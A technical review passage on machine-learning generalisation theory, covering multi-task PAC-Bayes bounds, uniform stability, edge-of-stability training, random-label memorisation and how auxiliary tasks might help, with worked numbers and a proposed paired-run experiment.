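$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\, \mathrm{kl}(\hat r_k | r_k) \le C + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_P\, \mathrm{KL}(Q_k \Vert P) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln\big( 2\sqrt{n_k} \big) .$$

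The bound is called fast because, when the training error is zero, the error bound shrinks like $1/n_k$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n_k}$, up to logarithmic factors. This follows because $\mathrm{kl}(0|r)$ is at least $r$.

This inequality holds for any training method and bounds the errors themselves, given the training errors, whereas stability bounds the average generalisation gap of one particular algorithm. Related tasks can also benefit from each other by sharing a prior that lies close to all their solutions.

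Suppose 100 tasks have 100 examples each and no training errors, and each task has a complexity term of 20 under a generic prior. If learning a shared prior adds 50 to the total but reduces each task's term to 2, the total falls from 2,000 to 250. At δ = 0.05, the bound on the average error falls from 0.21 to 0.054. This improvement is guaranteed only for the average. The same inequality still allows an error of 0.996 on any one task, because a single task could account for the whole sum.

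A large task has a better guarantee, because the bound on its error goes to zero as its own sample grows, even if the other samples stay small. Earlier fast bounds required equal sample sizes, and extending their proof directly would make the rate depend on the size of the smallest task. Zakerinia and Lampert compared the options on 953 classification tasks, each with between 102 and 22,530 training examples. They also made the tasks easier by adding a multiple of the label to the inputs. The table gives average errors in per cent, with all tasks weighted equally.

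| | Original tasks | Easiest version |
|---|---|---|
| training error | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| standard $1/\sqrt{n}$ bound | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| fast bound tied to the smallest task | 71.0 | 45.5 |
| new fast bound | 38.0 | 13.6 |

When tasks have different numbers of examples, one must also decide whether to count every task or every example equally. A company whose tasks are its customers might count customers equally if it wants each to be satisfied, but examples equally if it wants to minimise total mistakes. Counting examples equally gives large tasks more weight and makes the guarantees tighter. With this weighting, the new bound on the easiest version is 5.9 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent for the standard bound.

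How similar tasks must be for sharing to pay off is clearer in a simpler problem. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, consider $K$ tasks with $n$ examples each, where the best parameters of every task lie within a distance $h$ of a common centre. For estimating the means of normal distributions in $d$ dimensions, no method can guarantee an error on each task below the order of

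$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{nK}} + \min\Big\{ h, \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \Big\} + \frac{\varphi}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where φ is the fraction of tasks with corrupted data. Learning each task alone gives $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d = 100$, $n$ = 1,000, $K = 50$ and no corruption, this is 0.32, while the formula gives 0.045 for identical tasks and 0.145 for $h = 0.1$. Once $h$ reaches 0.32, sharing no longer helps. With only 100 examples per task, the threshold rises to 1, so tasks with little data can benefit from much less similar partners.

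If a tenth of the tasks are corrupt, the last term adds only 0.003. Several popular methods, including those that pull every task towards a shared centre, can add ten times as much in this example. Tian and colleagues give a method that filters out suspicious gradients and comes within logarithmic factors of the limit over a wide range of settings.

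## Why are the bounds loose for neural networks?

The bounds are loose mainly because uniform stability is too strong a requirement. A procedure that can fit random labels is not uniformly stable, so no proof based on uniform stability can give it a useful bound. The bounds are also loose because neural network training breaks their assumptions, and because they allow for the worst loss that satisfies those assumptions.

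### Training at the edge of stability

On a non-convex loss, the growth factors $1 + \alpha_t\beta$ multiply to about $\exp(\beta\sum_t \alpha_t)$ over a run. This product stays polynomial in $T$ only if the step sizes add up to order $\log T$, which is why the theorem needs steps of order $1/t$. Practical training uses much larger steps. When Ma and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, steps of order $1/\sqrt{t}$ converged faster than steps of order $1/t$ and gave better accuracy.

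Practical step sizes are also large for the curvature of the loss. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured the sharpness of the training loss, its curvature in the direction where it curves most (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). On a parabola with curvature $a$, a gradient step with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1 - \alpha a$, so training diverges once $a$ exceeds $2/\alpha$. With a curvature of 20, for example, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8 and training converges, but 0.11 gives −1.2 and it diverges.

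In their networks, full-batch gradient descent typically increased the sharpness until it reached $2/\alpha$. The sharpness then hovered at or just above that value, the edge of stability, while the training loss fluctuated in the short term but kept falling. A moderately smaller step size raises the threshold, and the sharpness rises to meet it. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness started rising at once and stopped only at the new threshold. Steps small enough to keep the sharpness below the threshold make training far too slow to be practical on standard CIFAR-10 networks. In a VGG network trained with almost infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying below the threshold would require a step size under 0.0009.

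The smoothness constant β is at least as large as the sharpness, so $\alpha\beta$ is at least about 2 at the edge of stability. The convex theorem allows steps of at most $2/\beta$, so training is at or beyond its limit even ignoring non-convexity. For non-convex losses, the growth factor $1 + \alpha\beta$ is at least 3. With α = 0.01, a sharpness of 200, $L = 1$ and $n$ = 10,000, the bound for a constant step size passes 1 at the thirteenth step. Shrinking the steps over time doesn't solve the problem for the VGG network, because keeping $q = \beta c$ at 1 would require $c$ to be at most 0.00045. The step sizes $c/t$ would then add up to only 0.005 over 100,000 steps, compared with 1.2 in the earlier example with β = 10.

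SGD on small batches behaves similarly if sharpness is measured on the batches rather than the full dataset. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, define batch sharpness as the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient. In their image-classification experiments, batch sharpness settled at $2/\alpha$ whatever the batch size, while full-batch sharpness settled lower, especially for small batches. Their June 2025 revision added a proof that the oscillations are unstable when batch sharpness exceeds $2/\alpha$. Because β must also bound the curvature of every batch's loss, $\alpha\beta$ is again at least about 2.

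Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the full-batch sharpness stays lower. Near the edge, the parameters oscillate along the sharpest direction, and wide oscillations push them towards regions of lower curvature. Let $p$ be the rate at which training would otherwise raise the sharpness, $s$ the strength of this restoring effect and $\sigma_u^2$ the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. The two effects balance when the mean squared oscillation is $2p/s$. Each step's noise adds $\alpha^2\sigma_u^2$ to this, so the step itself has to shrink the oscillation by the same amount. That requires the sharpness to be below $2/\alpha$ by

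$$\frac{\alpha\, s\, \sigma_u^2}{4p} .$$

If $p$ and $s$ stay the same, doubling the batch size roughly halves the noise variance and therefore this difference. Liao and colleagues found that the formula agreed with measurements on several types of network trained on CIFAR-10.

With Polyak momentum, the threshold for full-batch training becomes $(2 + 2\theta)/\alpha$, or $3.8/\alpha$ at θ = 0.9. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that with small batches, the effect of momentum also depends on the batch size. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) adds that gradient noise can also make the loss oscillate, so oscillations alone do not show that training has reached the edge.

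"Stability" in these papers refers to whether the optimiser diverges, not to how much one training example affects the trained model. Cohen and colleagues make no claim about generalisation. When two runs on neighbouring datasets are close together, a shared step multiplies their distance along the sharpest direction by about $|1 - \alpha a|$, which is 1 when $a = 2/\alpha$. Training at the edge therefore does not imply that the runs separate threefold at every step. A factor of 3 would require equally strong downward curvature, which the smoothness assumption allows.

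### Constants that grow with depth

The theorems also require $L$ and β to hold for all parameter values training might reach. In a linear network with ten layers and one weight per layer, the output is the input times the product of the weights, so the derivative with respect to one weight is the input times the product of the other nine. If every weight is 2 and the input is 1, each derivative is 512 and the gradient of the output has norm 1,619. For a loss with slope 1 in the output, $L^2$ is at least 2.6 million. Without a limit on the weights, no finite $L$ exists, and networks with ReLU units have no finite β because their losses have corners.

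### How much could a better proof gain?

Even if the assumptions held, a better proof could not improve the worst-case bound for convex losses, as the earlier example with opposite slopes shows. It could improve the strongly convex bound only by a constant factor. With $L = 1$, this factor is at most 32, because Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of $1/(16\gamma n)$ in *Stability of SGD*.

For non-convex losses with steps of $c/t$, the same paper states an upper bound of $2L^2T^q/n^{1+q}$ on shuffled data, but a one-parameter model is a counterexample, so the bound does not hold in general. If it did, it would match the paper's lower bound up to a constant. In the running example with $q = 1$, $L = 1$, $n$ = 10,000 and $T$ = 100,000, it would be 0.002, compared with 0.028 from Hardt and colleagues' theorem.

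Suppose all the shared examples have the same loss, which has a hilltop at the starting point and a downward curvature of 10 around it. The replaced example's loss has slope 1 there in one dataset and −1 in the other. Neither run moves until SGD reaches the replaced example. If this happens at step $k$, the runs move $0.1/k$ from the top in opposite directions. Each later shared step $t$ multiplies the distance between them by $1 + 1/t$, until each is 0.1 from the top, where the slope reaches its limit of 1. On shuffled data, $k$ is at most 315 with probability 0.0315, and the runs then end at least 0.2 apart. Including larger values of $k$, the expected distance is at least 0.012. If a test example's loss has slope 1 around the hilltop, its expected values for the two runs differ by at least this much, so ε is at least 0.012.

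The error in the proof comes from averaging over the step at which SGD first uses the replaced example. The distance bound for each of these cases still includes a factor of $1/n$ for the chance of drawing the example, even though SGD has certainly drawn it. The hilltop example also shows that the bound in Hardt and colleagues' theorem is at most about 2.3 times too large here. For other values of $q$, the same construction gives their rate of $T^{q/(q+1)}/n$ up to a constant, as long as that rate is below 1.

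A proof that uses only $L$, β and the step sizes therefore cannot give a much tighter bound. Real networks may well be far more stable than the worst case, but showing this requires more information about the loss or the data.

### Random labels

Knowing more about the loss cannot make a uniform stability bound tight if the training procedure can memorise. The evidence comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained the same networks with the same settings. These are their results, in per cent, without weight decay or data augmentation. The gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

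| Network | True labels: test accuracy | True labels: gap | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy | Random labels: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small Inception | 85.75 | 14.25 | 100.0 | 9.78 | 90.22 |
| small AlexNet | 76.07 | 23.93 | 99.82 | 9.86 | 89.96 |
| three hidden layers | 52.39 | 47.61 | 100.0 | 10.48 | 89.52 |
| one hidden layer | 50.51 | 49.49 | 99.34 | 10.61 | 88.73 |

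The argument against uniform stability takes four steps:

1. Keep the distribution of images, but draw each label uniformly from the ten classes, whatever the image shows. Every model then has an expected error rate of 0.9 on new examples.

2. If the network fits the random training labels, its training error is about 0, so its expected gap is about 0.9.

3. The swap argument holds for every distribution, including this one. The expected gap is therefore at most ε, which makes ε at least about 0.9.

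4. Uniform stability covers all pairs of neighbouring datasets, so its value does not depend on which distribution the user's data come from. It is at least about 0.9 for the true labels too, even though the small Inception network has a gap of only 0.14 on them.

In general, a procedure that reaches training accuracy $A$ on random labels with $K$ classes has

$$\varepsilon \ge A - \frac{1}{K}$$

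for the error rate. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 classes, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues reached a training accuracy of 95.2 per cent without tuning any settings. That makes ε at least 0.95.

The length of training is part of the procedure, and random labels took longer to fit than true ones, though only by a small constant factor. If training lasts only as long as the network needs to fit the true labels, training accuracy on random labels might be lower. An accuracy of 40 per cent on random labels from ten classes would still make ε at least 0.3, because chance accuracy on new examples is 10 per cent.

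For the error rate of a deterministic classifier, a lower bound of 0.9 adds little, because ε can only be 0 or 1. The SGD theorems concern the smooth training loss, and the same argument applies to it. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. When labels are uniformly random over ten classes, no model can have an expected cross-entropy below $\ln 10$. AlexNet and the fully connected networks reached a training loss of essentially zero on random CIFAR-10 labels, so their ε for cross-entropy is at least about 2.30. This is as large as the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability, though it is not strictly vacuous, because cross-entropy has no upper limit.

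These results are consistent with Hardt and colleagues' theorem, because a training schedule for which their bound is small cannot fit random labels. For example, half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label is a loss between 0 and 1. When labels are drawn at random from ten classes, its expected value on new data is at least 0.45. If ε is at most 0.028, the expected training loss must therefore stay above 0.42.

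### What this means for auxiliary losses

The same argument applies to training with an auxiliary loss. Suppose the end-task labels are randomised, the auxiliary data are left unchanged, and the network is trained on both losses as usual. If it still fits the random labels, its end-task ε is close to 1, and no bound based on uniform stability can show that the auxiliary loss improves generalisation, however closely related the two tasks are.

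For uniform stability to guarantee an error gap of at most 0.05 on ten classes, the auxiliary loss would have to keep the network's training accuracy on random labels at or below 15 per cent, barely above chance. The network would still need to fit the true labels well.

Some auxiliary losses do prevent memorisation, such as the one in the two-parameter example or a strongly convex loss with a large enough weight, though the strongly convex loss also restricts what the end task can learn.

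Experiments with ordinary regularisers suggest that memorisation is hard to prevent in large networks. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay. On ImageNet, training accuracy on random labels was still about 90 per cent with regularisation. AlexNet with weight decay, however, failed to converge on random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise concludes from these experiments that regularised networks usually still fit the training data extremely well, though not always near-perfectly.

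Networks also tend to have plenty of spare capacity. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ inputs of dimension $d$. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, each with 3,072 numbers, that is about 103,000 parameters. The small Inception network has 1.6 million. The theorem does not apply directly to Inception, which has a different architecture, but an auxiliary task would probably have to constrain a very large share of the network's parameters to stop it from memorising.

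The auxiliary loss may still reduce the gap on true labels. The random-label argument only rules out uniform stability as the explanation.

### Stability on the data at hand

Data-dependent notions of stability average over datasets from the actual distribution, so they do not depend on how the network behaves on random labels. On-average stability is close to the generalisation gap, by the swap argument. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues note that weaker notions of stability take the data into account but have been difficult to use effectively.

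But a proof then needs some assumption about the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* explains this using "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner beats chance on average over all possible labellings. Without such an assumption, one can provably prevent either overfitting or underfitting, but apparently not both.

Ma and colleagues' bound for homogeneous networks depends on such an assumption. It requires the training loss to stay above half of $\ell_{\min}$, the lowest population loss that weights of norm 1 can achieve. If the training loss fell below this level, the generalisation gap would be at least $\ell_{\min}/2$ no matter how large the sample is. The theorem therefore excludes networks that memorise noisy labels.

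### Measuring stability through predictions

Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, compares the predictions of two runs instead of their parameters. The distance between the runs follows a recursion like the one for SGD:

$$d_{t+1} \le a_t d_t + b_t .$$

Here $a_t$ is the factor by which step $t$ can multiply the existing distance, and $b_t$ is the distance the replaced example adds. Combining all the steps gives a bound on the final distance, and Katende calls this bound a certificate. If the certificate is small for every neighbouring dataset, the expected gap is also small.

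Katende also proves that this approach cannot explain every case of good generalisation. The proof uses linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the solution of smallest norm fits noisy training data exactly and can still predict well on average. Moving the parameters in some directions hardly affects predictions on average but strongly affects them at a few unusual points. Replacing one training example can shift the solution in such a direction, which barely changes the average risk but changes the loss at the worst test point by a constant amount. The certificate therefore cannot be small.

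The experiments use synthetic linear regression with 256 examples and 512 parameters, and compute the certificate from distances between parameters. The figures below are averages over five seeds, and all errors are mean squared errors.

| Training | Certificate | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent, step 0.05 | 0.0056 | 0.065 | 0.060 |
| gradient descent, step 0.4 | 0.0448 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
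| gradient descent, step 0.2 | 0.0224 | 0.065 | 0.060 |
| the same, with shuffled labels | 0.0185 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| SGD | 0.00009 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| Adam | 28.3 | 0.0003 | 0.220 |

An eightfold increase in step size raised the certificate eightfold but left the test error unchanged. Shuffling the labels also changed little, but this was not a real test of memorisation because gradient descent had not fitted the label noise in either case. Its training error was about 0.064, close to the noise variance of 0.0625. Adam, a close relative of AdamW, was the only method to fit its training data almost exactly. It had by far the largest certificate and a generalisation gap of 0.22.

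The certificate separated the one run that overfitted from the others, but its value is a poor guide to the size of the generalisation gap. Katende compares only selected neighbouring datasets, not the worst ones, so the values are diagnostics rather than guaranteed bounds. Katende leaves tests on deep networks to future work.

### Certified bounds for small networks

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* provides guarantees by bounding the parameters that training could have reached on other datasets. At every training step, the method keeps an interval for each parameter that contains its value under any dataset made by replacing up to $k$ examples in the actual one. After training, it passes test examples through the network with these intervals as weights. The width of the resulting loss interval limits how much those replacements can change the loss.

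To get from one observed dataset to a bound on the expected gap, the method also considers datasets further away, but gives them less weight. Let $U_k$ bound the stability at every dataset within $k$ replacements. For a discount rate ν, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \le \max_k \big( U_k\, e^{-\nu k} \big)\, \exp\!\Big( \nu\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{n\nu^2}{8} \Big) .$$

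With the default $\nu = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and δ = 0.05, the last factor is about 3.9 for any $n$. The discount weakens the random-label argument. With 500 examples and two classes, random labels differ from the true ones on about 250 examples, and the discount at that distance is about 0.00001, so datasets with random labels have almost no influence on the bound, even if the network would memorise them.

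The bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than those from other methods that guarantee a valid result, but the trained networks were small. Most experiments used 500 training examples and hidden layers of width 16. The tasks were separating odd from even MNIST digits, animals from other objects in ten ImageNet classes, and hate speech from other tweets. For the last two, the network was a small classifier on top of a frozen image or language model, so the bounds do not cover the training of the large model.

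Clipping the gradients also kept the parameters close to their starting values. With a step size of 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 and 200 steps, no parameter can move by more than 1. Larger thresholds loosened the bounds. Adding hidden layers also loosened them, because the intervals widen as they pass through the network.

Estimating $U_k$ from a validation set loosens the bound further. With 1,000 validation examples, 100 values of $k$ and a 5 per cent failure probability for this estimate, the correction for sampling error alone is about $0.019M$, where $M$ is the range of possible losses. This correction is multiplied by 3.9, so the final bound cannot be below about $0.075M$, however stable training is.

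The guarantee also bounds only the expected gap. A separate result bounds the gap on the dataset actually used, but it multiplies the largest certified change in loss over all possible datasets by $1 + \sqrt{2n\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is about 56 for 500 examples at δ = 0.05.

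## Does measured stability explain when auxiliary tasks help?

It is not known whether measured stability explains when auxiliary tasks help, because there seems to be no published experiment that measures stability with and without an auxiliary loss. In ordinary training, two runs whose training sets differ in one example tend to drift apart as the generalisation gap grows. But auxiliary tasks can also help by reducing gradient noise or by steering training away from poor solutions, and neither requires a smaller gap. They may also lead the network to more useful features, which could shrink the gap for reasons other than stability.

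### Pairs of runs that differ in one example

The paired runs of Hardt and colleagues, which the first section introduced, covered four quite different set-ups:

| Data | Network | Training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | batches of 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | three convolutional layers with pooling | constant step sizes; no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation |
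| ImageNet | AlexNet | data augmentation, regularisation and dropout |
| Penn Treebank | recurrent network with two layers of 200 units | batches of 20; no dropout |

In all of them, the distance between the two networks' parameters grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the bound grows exponentially. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, replacing cross-entropy with a squared loss somewhat reduced both the gap and the distance. On ImageNet, network size affected the gap much less than step size did.

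These results fit the stability account but are weak evidence for it. Within a single run, the distance and the gap both start at zero and rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The step-size result is also weak evidence, because after a given number of epochs a run with smaller steps has usually fitted its training data less well, and that alone tends to make the gap smaller.

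Stopping at the same training loss instead can reverse the result. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained image classifiers until the cross-entropy reached 0.01 (*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, 2019). When two networks differed only in learning rate, the one with the larger rate had the smaller generalisation gap in about 87 per cent of comparisons.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states the swap identity as a proposition: the expected gap equals average stability, the average change in loss on the replaced example. Measuring this change is therefore a way of measuring the gap that takes more computation, and it can't explain why the gap is small. An explanation has to use a different measurement, such as the distance between the parameters trained with and without the replacement, or the change in predictions on other inputs.

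### Predicting the gap from a single network

Measuring stability takes at least two training runs. To save computation, most empirical work has looked for a number that can be computed from a single trained network and used to predict its generalisation gap. These studies did not test twin runs, but they show how easily a plausible measure can fail.

Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings, including depth, dropout and learning rate, with three values of each, giving 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. With repetitions and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks and compared over 40 measures. They scored each measure by how well it ranked networks that differed in one setting. A score of 1 means the measure always ranks them in the order of their generalisation gaps, and −1 means it always reverses that order.

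| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.516 |
| path norm (combines the products of weights along all paths through the network) | 0.311 |
| variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.292 |
| number of parameters | −0.154 |
| steps needed to reach a training loss of 0.1 | −0.279 |
| distance of the parameters from their starting point | −0.341 |
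| bound based on the product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.434 |

The negative score for the number of steps means that networks that took longer to fit their data tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Hardt and colleagues had suggested the opposite rule, which was to try many settings and keep the one that reaches a low training error soonest. Their theorem is consistent with this result because it gives a smaller bound for fewer steps only if the other constants stay the same. Much of the negative correlation came from settings that both slow training and regularise it. The score was −0.861 when only dropout varied and −0.628 when only weight decay did. When only depth varied, the score was 0.440, so faster networks tended to generalise better.

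An average score can hide complete failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that a theory should be judged by its weakest prediction. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and scored each measure by its worst case. For every measure, there was some change of settings where it predicted the direction of the change in generalisation wrongly every time. Most measures handled changes in training set size well, but changes in width and depth were difficult for all of them.

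Some of this failure is unavoidable. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that for overparameterised models, no bound computed from only the training set and the trained model can be close to the true test loss for every algorithm and every data distribution. Stability bounds also use information about the algorithm, but they still face a trade-off between the algorithm's accuracy and the bound's tightness. If an algorithm is accurate on certain distributions, no bound for it can be tight on every distribution.

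Parameter-based measures have another weakness, which also matters for twin runs. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but can greatly change the distance between two networks. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) found large effects of this general kind when they trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. The test error hardly changed, but on small training sets the path norm was about 100,000 with SGD and momentum and around 0.1 with Adam at the same learning rate. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold brought the path norm back to at least 100,000.

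More recent results are better, if uneven. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) reports that its measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the gap across 84 networks. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure both sharpness and complexity for each network instead of relying on one number. If one network is lower on both than another, it should have the smaller gap, and they count how often this fails. They tried sixteen pairs of measures. Suitable pairs worked well across many architectures, optimisers and datasets, though even the best left some cases unexplained. Measuring complexity from a network's outputs was more reliable than measuring it from its weights.

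This suggests that a test of auxiliary learning should give more weight to changes in predictions than to distances between parameters. An auxiliary loss may well change the scale of the weights, and a smaller distance would then be weak evidence of greater stability.

### Gains from less gradient noise

Milanesio and colleagues show how an auxiliary task can help when every training example is new and there is therefore no generalisation gap to reduce.

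A fixed teacher network generates the labels, and a student network with the same number of hidden neurons learns from them. The two tasks share the student's first layer. Each task has its own output weights, $v$ for the main task and $u$ for the auxiliary one, and independent label noise. In the linear version, the student already has the teacher's output weights and learns only the first layer. The teacher's weights are therefore optimal for both tasks, so the auxiliary task has no bias.

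With a constant step size α, the student never settles exactly at the optimum, because the noise in each label keeps pushing it away. A single parameter shows how large the remaining error is. Suppose each step multiplies the parameter's distance from the optimum by $1 - \alpha$ and adds noise of variance $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. The mean squared distance $C$ settles where the two effects balance:

$$C = (1-\alpha)^2 C + \alpha^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{so} \quad C \approx \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{2}.$$

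Now give the main task weight $a$ and the auxiliary task weight $b$. If the tasks are identical, both gradients pull towards the same point, so the effective step size is $\alpha(a+b)$. The two label errors are independent and partly cancel, which reduces the effective noise variance to $\sigma^2(a^2+b^2)/(a+b)^2$. The long-run error is proportional to the product of the two. For tasks whose output weights have correlation ρ and equal norm, Milanesio and colleagues derive the general result for small steps, relative to training on the main task alone with $a = 1$:

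$$\text{relative error} = \frac{a^2 + ab(1-\rho^2) + b^2\rho^2}{a+b}.$$

With $a = 1$, this is the formula from the first section, which has its largest gain, 17 per cent, at $b \approx 0.41$. Equal weights of 1 give no gain, because halving the noise variance only offsets the effect of doubling the step size.

The noise in the auxiliary labels determines how much weight the task should get. If its standard deviation is δ times that of the main task's noise, the best weight is $\sqrt{1 + 1/\delta^2} - 1$, and any weight above $1/\delta^2$ does harm:

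| δ | Best weight | Reduction in error for identical tasks | Harmful above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 38% | 4 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 17% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 6% | 0.25 |

Correlation affects the size of the gain but not the best weight. The reduction is proportional to $\rho^2$, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a quarter of the values in the table. The sign of the correlation makes no difference, because the auxiliary output weights can be the negative of the main ones without changing what the first layer has to learn.

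These results keep the main task's weight at 1. In practice the weights often add up to 1, as they do in Dery and colleagues' method, and the comparison then changes completely. For equally noisy labels, the relative error is:

| Auxiliary weight $b$ | Unrelated task (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | Identical task (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.625 |

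Adding an unrelated task reduces the main task's weight to $1 - b$, which has the same effect as multiplying the step size by $1 - b$ in ordinary training. At equal weights, every auxiliary task halves the error, whether or not it is related to the main task. If an experiment compared this mixture with ordinary training at the original step size, the auxiliary task would appear to produce a gain that lowering the learning rate alone would achieve.

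For nonlinear networks, Milanesio and colleagues solve the balance between noise and contraction numerically. The results agree with simulations for step sizes up to about 0.01, and the overall pattern is similar. However, this theory only describes students that reach the neighbourhood of the teacher's weights. In a preliminary test with 30 teachers and 30 starting points for each, 457 of the 900 students got there without an auxiliary task and 825 with one. This effect is much larger than the 17 per cent, and the noise theory does not explain it because it concerns whether students find a good solution at all.

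### Gains from a narrower choice of features

Caruana's older explanation, that related tasks lead to a useful shared representation, also has a mathematical version. Garg and Liang (2020), in *Functional Regularization for Representation Learning*, treat the auxiliary task as a restriction on the representations a network can use. For example, if a network makes its prediction from a representation of the input, requiring it to also reconstruct the input from that representation rules out some representations.

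In the simplest case there are finitely many representations, and at least one of them allows perfect performance on both tasks. Let $F$ be the number of possible predictors and $H_{\text{aux}}$ the number of representations with a low auxiliary loss. With enough unlabelled data, the number of labelled examples that guarantees an error of at most $r$ with probability $1 - \delta$ is

$$\frac{1}{r}\Big( \ln F + \ln H_{\text{aux}} + \ln\frac{2}{\delta} \Big).$$

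Without the auxiliary task, the total number of representations replaces $H_{\text{aux}}$. Suppose there are 100 predictors and a trillion representations, of which only a thousand pass the auxiliary test. For $r = \delta = 0.05$, the auxiliary task reduces the number of labelled examples needed from about 720 to about 300. Ruling out all but one in a billion representations saves just over half of the labels, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of representations. Garg and Liang note that the saving is significant only if the remaining set is exponentially smaller than the full set.

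The filter also has to keep the right representations. In one of the paper's examples, the label is the sum of all the input's coordinates, and the auxiliary task is to predict the first coordinate from the others. If the coordinates are independent, the others carry no information about the first, so the task is useless. If they are all equal, the task leads the model to the one number that determines the label. The good representation doesn't need an especially low auxiliary loss, as long as few others do as well or better, but too strict a requirement on that loss may rule it out.

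This argument is about capacity, like the older bounds in the first section, and the random-label problem applies to it too. If a network can satisfy the auxiliary task and still fit random end-task labels, the auxiliary task hasn't ruled out enough functions for the bound to be useful. Garg and Liang expect it to rule out enough to prevent this, but they leave a thorough investigation to future work.

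Their main experiments used synthetic data designed to satisfy the assumptions. With an autoencoder as the auxiliary task, 500 labelled examples were enough to match the error of ordinary training with 10,000. Part of this gain probably came from easier optimisation, because the error of ordinary training stopped falling after about 2,000 examples.

They also trained 1,000 networks with the auxiliary task and 1,000 without it, recorded each network's outputs on the test set, and plotted these in two dimensions using t-SNE. The networks with the auxiliary task formed a compact group, while the others were widely scattered. This is the closest existing result to a measurement of stability under auxiliary training. But the runs were independent of each other, so the scatter does not isolate the effect of a single training example. t-SNE can also distort distances.

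### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would add an auxiliary loss to Hardt and colleagues' design. The two networks in each pair would train on end-task datasets that differ in one example, and some pairs would train with the auxiliary loss and others without it. The auxiliary data would have to be separate from the end-task data and the same for both networks in a pair. AANG's objectives would be unsuitable because they reuse the end-task text. A third group of pairs would use the auxiliary inputs with shuffled targets, to show whether the auxiliary task's content matters.

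Networks trained with and without the auxiliary loss need to be compared in two ways, and saving them at regular intervals would allow both comparisons from the same runs. The first is after the same number of end-task steps of the same size, so that the effects of a lower learning rate or of using the end-task data less are not attributed to the auxiliary loss. The second is at the same end-task training loss, because a network that has fitted its training data less closely usually has a smaller generalisation gap. The losses would have to match closely, because in Jiang and colleagues' study even the small differences in final training loss around the target of 0.01 were correlated with the gap.

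*Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) notes that stability can be defined with the same random seed for both runs or with independent seeds. Independent seeds alone can give two networks very different parameters, which would hide the effect of one example, so the same seed is the better choice here. Training a few pairs of networks on identical data with the same seed would show how far runs drift apart from rounding on parallel hardware alone.

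For each pair, one would record three things:

- the distance between the shared layers, relative to the size of their weights;
- the average change in the predicted probabilities on new end-task inputs;
- the gap, from the training set and a large test set.

Estimating the gap from the replaced examples would be far less efficient than using a test set. If the gap in error rate is about 0.15, detecting a difference of 0.03 between two groups with a standard error of 0.01 would take more than 1,000 pairs in each group. A single network evaluated on 10,000 test examples gives a standard error of about 0.004.

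*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the change in predictions between two runs that start from the same point and differ in one training example. It splits the change into two parts. The first is the effect of the replaced example's initial gradient. The second arises because the replacement also alters how the rest of the training data affect the test predictions. An auxiliary loss could reduce either part, and computing them separately would show which.

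The explanations make different predictions:

| How the auxiliary task helps | End-task training loss after equal steps | Gap at equal training loss | The same gap with shuffled targets | Change in predictions within a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| less sensitivity to each example | no lower | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| less gradient noise | lower | unchanged | unchanged | about the same |
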